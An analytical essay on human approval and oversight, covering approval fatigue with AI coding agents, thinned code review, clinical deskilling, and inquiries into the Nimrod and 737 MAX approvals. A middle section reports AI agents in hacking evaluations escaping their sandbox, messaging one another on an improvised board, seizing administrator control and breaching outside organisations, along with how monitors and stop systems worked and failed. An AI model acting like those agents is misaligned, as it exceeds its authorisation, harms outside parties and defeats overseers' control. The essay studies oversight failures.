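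Users' settings are clearer evidence of approval fatigue, because people who switch prompts off cannot be reviewing them. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a command. By June 2026, about half of the agent's command-line users had written their own rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Skipping prompts may have been sensible for some users, such as those working on an isolated machine where the agent could do little damage.

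Anthropic responded by changing the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Since 14 August, an automatic check has reviewed the agent's actions in these sessions and blocked risky ones, unless the user has chosen another setting.

### One dangerous command per session

To justify the change, Anthropic compared the automatic check with 1,053 professional testers it hired for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers refused, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

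The published counts are enough to work out how often the testers and the check missed the same command.

| | Check blocked it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, as the simple formula for several checks in a row assumes, testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they refused only 6. A shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance, so some commands probably looked harmless enough that both the testers and the check missed them.

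A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. On these figures, also asking a person about every command would add many interruptions but little safety. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. A firmer test would randomly assign each tester to see the dangerous command at, say, the 5th prompt or the 55th.

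The testers had nothing at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and no damage could follow. The cost-benefit model predicts that they would check less than developers protecting their own work. But every session contained a dangerous command. Such commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so people would have even less reason to expect one. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what developers catch at work. Even so, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

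Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic both built and tested the check, and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use the new mode complete about 25% more code changes. Two outside firms attacked the check to look for weaknesses, but neither compared it with human reviewers. That comparison matters most here and still needs to be repeated independently.

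Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real sessions in May and June. Among sessions its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

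The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 flagged sessions in each mode were seriously harmful. That would be 6.3% of 1,000 flagged manual sessions, but 2.4% of 2,600 flagged automatic sessions. The comparison is only weak support without the share of all sessions that were harmful in each mode.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice relies on attention that most of Anthropic's testers didn't give, though a developer who faces one such decision a week may give it more thought than she gives her fiftieth prompt of the day.

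### A company that doubled its output

Code review provides a longer record of people approving work. At most software companies, a developer proposes a change and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer is in a similar position to the approver but can read the code being approved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by completed changes per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time developers were proposing an average of 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2.

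The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, because the company had more active developers as well. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

As the company made more changes, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

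| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more changes, but the number of unreviewed changes grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits the idea that people have a limited budget for careful work, which Beautement, Sasse and Wonham drew from interviews about security rules. As changes increased, reviewers seem to have spent the same effort on a few and let the rest through. Automated review took over part of the work, and its coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

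Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written changes as with others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The labelled changes may have been harder in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with blind trust in AI code.

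*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a wider study of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a minority of very productive contributors rather than from a general habit of skipping review for AI code.

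He and colleagues found no sign that the thinner review led to a sudden drop in quality. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

These measures would miss many problems, because people revert a change only after noticing that it caused trouble, and they were reading less of the code. For example, a change that stores passwords in plain text may go unnoticed until someone steals them. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Developers may have been using AI to fix old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones, but He and colleagues had no data to settle which.

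The stable figures could mean that automated reviewers were a good substitute, that human review hadn't been catching many serious faults, or that the damage will take longer to appear. The company could find out by planting the same faults in changes that go through full human review, silent approval or automated review, and counting how many are caught in each case. Results might be worse at other companies, since this one was keen on AI and had many new projects, where the tools worked best.

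### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Software reviewers who read less code may also get worse at reading it, but the company's records don't measure skill. The best data on loss of skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it, when doctors were using AI only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5;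 results summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later examinations, but they found them in 145.

The later patients differed from the earlier ones in ways that could have affected the detection rate, but the best-documented difference should have raised it. Men made up 38% of the earlier patients and 45% of the later ones, and examinations found adenomas considerably more often in men. Other differences could have lowered it, and Zhou points out that it isn't fully clear how patients were selected for AI-free examinations.

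Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have moved the camera more quickly or searched less thoroughly when AI wasn't marking the screen. Doctors can correct reduced effort much faster than they can regain lost skill, but the study didn't report how long they spent looking, which would have helped to tell the two apart.

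*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Norway that found no such fall. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

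| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors appear to have kept part of their gain, but they were also seeing older patients by then. After adjustment for such differences, their detection rate was about the same as at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a decline of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a growth, but not with the 31% decline that Budzyń and colleagues estimated.

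The two studies may not conflict. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. They also stopped using it altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. The Norwegian trial is reassuring about a few months' use of one product, but it had only 13 doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

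Other evidence is sparse. Sánchez's review of clinical reasoning found only one study with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues that suggested lasting improvement instead. The claim that overseeing AI makes experts less skilled therefore remains plausible but unproven, and it rests mainly on one non-randomised comparison. A benefits agency could collect its own evidence cheaply by giving every caseworker a few claims each month without the tool's score and tracking how well she judges them.

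### What reviewers and other workers say

Records can show that a reviewer approved a change without comment, but only the reviewer knows whether she read it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools were widely available. Most of them were reviewing code that colleagues had produced with AI, and some also used AI agents to help them review.

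Of the respondents who could compare their work with the period before AI, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said easier. Nearly half (47%) said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. More than half felt more mentally drained by reviewing. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

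About half of reviewers also said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, and a quarter said it had become less common. Reviewers used to adjust their scrutiny to what they knew of the author, and could skim a careful colleague's work. Some said they could no longer do this because they didn't know how much of the work the colleague had done or even read.

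Using AI to review didn't clearly relieve the pressure. Developers who used it were slightly more likely to find the volume difficult, perhaps because that difficulty had led them to try it. The measures they rated most helpful moved work back to authors, such as requiring them to check their own changes before asking for a review. These ratings are opinions, and Newman and colleagues didn't test whether any of the measures led people to find more faults.

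*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a separate survey of people who review AI-written changes, also found that most reported having more changes to review, as well as low-effort submissions from newcomers.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI for a task. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. This fits the cost-benefit model, which would predict less checking by someone who believes the AI is seldom wrong. But the finding is a correlation between self-reports, and someone who accepted an answer without thinking may not remember that there was anything to think about.

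Some people who supervise an AI system try to check more than they have time for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran design workshops with 12 people with experience marking students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks for 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, but found this inefficient and frustrating, and concluded that it couldn't be done in the time.

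On reflection, participants preferred to look at selected cases, such as unusual answers, extreme marks, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. One participant who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad because he could only take marks away from those students. Two groups designed a screen without an "accept" button for each answer, since such a button encourages people to judge every answer. Participants also said they hadn't understood what overseeing the system was supposed to involve. With 12 participants and no count of the errors they caught, the workshops can't show which approach works best. They do suggest that telling a caseworker to "oversee the tool" is too vague, and that her manager should specify which files she has to open.

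Other workers make little use of AI tools. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, interviewed 15 people at an international financial firm, including security analysts, data scientists and managers. The firm had AI tools for detecting attacks, but analysts rarely used them, partly because they distrusted the output, worried about their jobs and had no good way to report mistakes to the people who built the tools. A campaign against over-trust would make this problem worse at that firm.

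### Where accounts and records disagree

The survey by Newman and colleagues and the records that He and colleagues analysed come from different companies, so they can only be compared indirectly. But both companies had widespread access to AI tools and a rising volume of code. The survey and the records agree on some points but not others.

| | What developers in the survey said | What the other company's records show |
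|---|---|---|
| Workload | 56% find it harder to keep up, 22% easier | The number of changes per reviewer doubled |
| Changes completed without review | 19% see this more often, 14% less often | The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32% |
| Quality of review | 78% say AI has improved their own, 4% say it is worse | The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% |

People seem to report their workload fairly accurately, probably because they feel it every day. Missed reviews are hard for them to report accurately. The survey asked developers how often a change they had wanted to review went through without them, but a busy reviewer may never learn of most such changes. One interviewee reported usually recognising them only in hindsight.

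The disagreement about quality has two possible explanations. Reviewers may be overrating their own work, as some freelancers in the password-storage experiment did, or the records may undercount good reviews. In the survey, 71% said they now focused more on questions such as whether a change was well designed and solved the right problem. In the records, a reviewer who considers the design carefully, finds no problems and approves without comment looks the same as one who never opened the file.

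In the survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved their reviews, but 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Both could be true if AI finds the small faults and reviewers stop looking for large ones. Researchers could check this by planting both kinds of fault in code, asking reviewers how thorough they had been, and comparing their answers with the faults they caught.

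The findings also depend on who answers. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated the same mistakes, but survey respondents said both problems had become slightly less common. The researchers had mostly chosen the interviewees for their heavy reviewing load. Only about 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and those with the longest queues may have had no time to reply.

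### What directors can say about themselves

There is much less evidence about approvers, such as board members and senior managers. Many polls ask directors about AI, but they mostly ask how prepared directors feel, and consultancies and technology firms that sell AI advice or products run a large share of them. Confidence is a poor measure of directors' ability, as it was for the professionals who predicted the results of product tests.

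A more useful survey would show directors a statement, such as that the benefits tool is 92% accurate, and have them list what else they would want to know. The answers would show how many directors ask what share of the bad claims the tool finds. Directors could also rate how well prepared they felt, which would show whether the confident ones asked better questions.

The record of the 802 developers comes closest to evidence of what a senior approver sees. The chief technology officer had chosen one measure of success, completed changes per engineer, and it more than doubled. An executive who also asked about quality would have learned that reverts were stable. She could not have learned from either figure that people had stopped reviewing about a third of the changes.

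He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. An executive who cannot read code can still ask for those figures. She should be careful about setting a target for the number of written comments, because a reviewer under pressure can write "looks good" on every change in a few seconds.

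## Inquiries into failed checks and approvals

After an accident, investigators can question the approver and read the emails, minutes and test results the approver had at the time. They can then work out the order of decisions, what each person knew, and which facts never reached someone who needed them. None of the experiments on lay judges who cannot verify a claim examined a real approval this closely.

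An accident inquiry can't show how often the same conduct did no harm. Suppose 1,000 officials each sign a safety document without reading it, and errors in 2 of the documents lead to accidents. Investigators will find an unread document both times, but nobody will investigate the other 998 signatures. Documents that officials have read can lead to accidents too, so estimating how much reading helps also requires the accident rate for those documents.

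Hindsight can also distort an inquiry's judgement. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people judged the same medical decision more harshly when they knew it had turned out badly. An alert that looks like an obvious warning after a break-in may have looked like dozens of harmless ones when it arrived. A fair judgement has to rest on what the person could have known and done at the time.

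### Before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the agents, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI described these decisions in a technical report published on 26 August.

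| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
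| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, which had crashed | Responders took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Evaluations resumed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Staff stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew, which is less exact. Responders came across the message board again on 27 June, but a week later the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know it existed or see why it mattered.

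OpenAI's account of 27 June gives no reason for the advice to continue. The activity may have looked like the test working as intended. An evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so responders had to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which can show some of the same signs. They may also have considered the alert dealt with once they found its cause. Still, they knew that agents were using the board to move through the network. They could have paused the run while they asked whether any agent had got further, and a team elsewhere in the company could have told them what had happened in May.

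The restart on 7 July is the decision most like an approval. Whoever agreed to it knew that responders had blocked the known weaknesses. But agents had been finding ways round their restrictions for at least six weeks, so this was not good evidence of safety. It would have been if the agents had only stumbled on a single weakness. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

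OpenAI didn't discover its own part in the attack until a week after it ended. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took longer to discover another intrusion. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation on 18 June. OpenAI found this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

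OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and admitted weaknesses in how it escalated warnings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on how the models behaved. The fullest public account of the decisions staff made is OpenAI's own, and the company has an obvious interest in how those decisions are portrayed.

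OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, and they let the evaluation continue.

### The new rules and their first test

In August OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection without anyone exceeding either limit.

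Under the new duty to pause, an evaluation stops after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had decided that it must stop. The new rule makes sense if a needless pause does much less harm than a break-in. If a pause wastes 10 hours of work and a break-in takes 5,000 hours to deal with, pausing saves work on average as long as more than 1 alert in 500 is real.

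OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It was still building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answered an alert. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the monitoring is estimated to need roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

A real incident tested the rules on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times.

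| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert at the highest level |
| 10:05 | A reviewer sees the alert |
| about 10:35 | The 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm run out |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

The alert was correct, and it reached a person within 15 minutes of the first reply. But the run then continued about two hours longer than the rule allowed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped."

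That explanation suggests that the automatic stop made the human check worse. If staff expect a system to stop every dangerous run, they may assume that a run still going isn't dangerous. This is close to an error of omission. Under the August rule, staff had to decide whether the alert was false. It would have been safer to tell them to stop the run themselves whenever the automatic stop failed.

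The harm was slight. The agent asked the chatbot for the capital of France and then sent 18 more messages. But OpenAI's later review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitoring had rated some of these cases as less severe than it should have. Mediafax reports that OpenAI also found a mistake in how some alerts were interpreted. If an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, this counted as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services.

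Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

In November OpenAI announced a central stop system. According to *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself breaks down. This speed would have made little difference on 20 September, when a reviewer had seen the alert 149 minutes before the run ended, because most of that time passed before anyone decided to act.

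OpenAI described a more important change later in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company says its system now alerts staff and automatically pauses the work if a frontier research model reaches the internet. In August, it had described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as its end goal. If the new system works as described, a run will no longer continue because a slow or confused reviewer fails to act.

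There is little evidence on whether it works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room. The company has also given no figures on how often staff or monitors use it to stop jobs, or how many of those stops follow false alerts. False alerts matter because researchers who keep losing work to them will press for exemptions. So far, the public record of the remedies consists of one real incident, in which the automatic stop failed and people responded late, and OpenAI's own descriptions of what it has built since.

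### Other AI companies' checks

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

A misconfigured evaluation is a developer's failure rather than an approver's. Someone has to confirm that a sealed test environment really is sealed, but skipping this step has no visible effect, because the test runs just as well with an internet connection. An automatic check could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before every run, and block the run if it connects. This wouldn't catch a capable agent that finds a new way out. OpenAI now says it has teams of its own models try to escape, which is a harder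 test.

Deadlines have also affected pre-release checks. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, whereas GPT-4 testers had had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

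OpenAI's public position has changed a good deal since then. Its August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes a two-week pause in one type of training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its safety standards, including one called GPT-6.1 Astra, and that models must now pass a safety review before each stage from research to public release. Neither account gives the number of days testers have, so it isn't clear whether the 2025 complaint still holds. More testing isn't automatically safer, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and testing a model without its usual safeguards for longer means relying on the sandbox for longer.

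In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a run of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI had to do with the outages. Such a rule gives senior engineers the power to refuse a change, but no extra time to review it. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers each proposed about 44 changes a month. A senior engineer responsible for approving the work of five such developers would have about ten changes a day to review, which would take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. Reviewers at that company let more changes through without comment as the volume rose, so requiring senior approval may not add much scrutiny.

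### A safety case that its approvers did not read

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every OpenAI research job that uses agents must now have an approved safety case. The best-documented example of such an approval failing comes from British military aviation.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated at the government's request and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the danger had existed for decades, and that a safety case drawn up shortly before the accident should have revealed it.

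BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, analysed the hazards. A project team in the Ministry of Defence was responsible for accepting the work, with advice from QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to be independent. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but at a meeting in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives had deliberately not told their customer there how much work remained.

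The approvers could have found out simply by reading the reports. The project team didn't read them carefully and left the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of the reports. When the project team later went through the remaining hazards itself, it rated the risk of this fire as tolerable.

Judging that risk correctly took engineering knowledge, but anyone could have counted the open hazards on the list and asked why so many were unresolved in a document that was supposedly complete. An engineer could then have inspected the compartment where the fuel pipes and the hot duct lay close together.

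Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 fire in 100,000 hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one fire in the next 100,000 hours would be 63%. The assumption also helps to explain why the reports went unread, since the cost-benefit model predicts that people who expect to find nothing will check little.

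He also criticized safety cases in general. Many were too long, used obscure language and were produced by outside contractors with little help from the people who flew or maintained the aircraft. The people who wrote them set out to show that a system was safe rather than to find out what could go wrong. Recchia and colleagues saw something similar in people who became more confident in an AI's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong.

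He recommended calling the documents "risk cases", to remind authors of their purpose, and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. He wanted the people who run a system to write them where possible. He also wanted an independent regulator for military aircraft, and for specific, named people to be personally responsible for airworthiness. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

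The director of the benefits agency could ask for a single page listing every unresolved problem with the screening tool, who is responsible for each, and what would happen if the problem turned out to be real. If the developers list none, she should ask how they looked for problems.

### A flight-control function approved in pieces

The Nimrod's approvers had the important facts and didn't read them. With the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the approvers never received them.

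Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration had approved the aircraft. It had delegated much of the detailed design checking to Boeing employees, as the law allowed.

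Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the function to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the engineers who certified the design and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need said they didn't. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

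The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the approval went wrong. Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function in its documents. The information was scattered across them, and the FAA wasn't involved closely enough to piece it together. The panel believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because MCAS used the tail in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that MCAS could overpower the pilot's controls.

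The FAA's staff were experts, but they were in much the same position as the director with the supplier's filter. They could have asked what had changed since Boeing's last safety assessment, what would happen if the sensor failed, and whether one document described everything the function could do. A Boeing engineer had already asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee published the email in its final report in September 2020.

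The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within about 4 seconds. Several Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA knew of the test, but nobody told the agency, and no rule clearly required them to.

The joint panel made twelve recommendations, including that the FAA assess how a change affects the whole aircraft, get involved earlier in new designs, test assumptions about how pilots respond, and protect the employees who do delegated work from undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over whom they choose for delegated work.

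### What the approvers lacked

The people checking the 737 MAX and the Nimrod took different shortcuts. The Nimrod team signed a document without reading it, and the FAA relied on the manufacturer to tell it what was important. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after finding the cause of an alert, and its reviewer in September seems to have waited for another safeguard to act. But in most of these decisions, someone else already knew the fact the decision-maker lacked.

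| Decision | The missing fact | Who already had it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restarts its evaluations, July 2026 | Agents had been passing each other messages and reaching the internet for weeks | An internal team and, in part, the responders of 27 June |
| OpenAI's run continues, September 2026 | Whether staff should stop a run that the automatic system had left running | Possibly nobody |
| Ministry of Defence accepts the Nimrod analysis, 2004 | Much of the analysis was unfinished | BAE Systems, and anyone who read its reports |
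| FAA agrees to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Boeing had extended the function to low speeds | Boeing and FAA flight-test staff |

A better-trained approver would have helped in some of these cases, but each organisation could have done more by making sure the fact was passed on. Inquiries tend to produce this pattern to some extent, because investigators know with hindsight which fact mattered and can search thousands of messages for someone who mentioned it. At the time, the engineer's question about the sensor was one of many about a new aircraft.

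### Was understanding the problem?

Some people think that staff in these organisations knew enough to act but had reasons not to, or lacked the power to, so the approvers' understanding was not the problem. California takes this view of OpenAI, which it sued on 16 November. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out that no court has tested the allegations.

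The two explanations lead to different predictions. If understanding failed, the people who didn't act should be those who didn't grasp the danger. If incentives or authority failed, there should be people who saw the danger and kept quiet, or who objected and were overruled.

OpenAI's record offers some evidence for each side. According to KPBS, the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If so, some people had understood the risk but hadn't been able to get a safeguard in place. But once the leaders understood what had happened in July, they stopped evaluations and later paused training, at considerable cost. That fits a failure of understanding, although a company would also do this after public embarrassment.

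Authority looks like a clearer weakness. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of internal experts recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. On-call staff far below that level made the decision of 27 June, when they "advised" that the run needn't stop. OpenAI's later promise to clarify who can stop or restart a run suggests that this had been unclear. In September the reviewer had a correct alert, and under the August rules responders could end a run and were supposed to pause if in doubt, but the response still took two and a half hours. Confusion over whether to act is enough to explain that delay, without ignorance of the danger or pressure to launch a product.

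The belief that the Nimrod was already safe explains the failures at both the Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ more simply than pressure on the ministry does. Haddon-Cave placed much of the blame on years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, where financial targets had come to matter more than airworthiness. But that doesn't obviously explain why QinetiQ, which the ministry was paying for independent advice, read nothing. A lack of technical understanding also explains rather little, since people can notice that a report is unfinished without an engineering degree.

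The evidence that incentives played a part is strongest for the 737 MAX. Boeing was racing to catch up with a rival Airbus aircraft. The House committee found that Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots, so describing MCAS more fully could have cost Boeing a great deal. The committee also described a separate safety dispute over the protection of the aircraft's rudder cables, in which FAA specialists understood the problem and objected, but their managers overruled them.

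After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, or one every two or three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came within about three months of the estimate. By then the FAA understood far more about MCAS and had full authority to ground the fleet, so ignorance of MCAS no longer explained its decision. It may still have misjudged the pilots, because it was relying on a reminder to them about how to respond.

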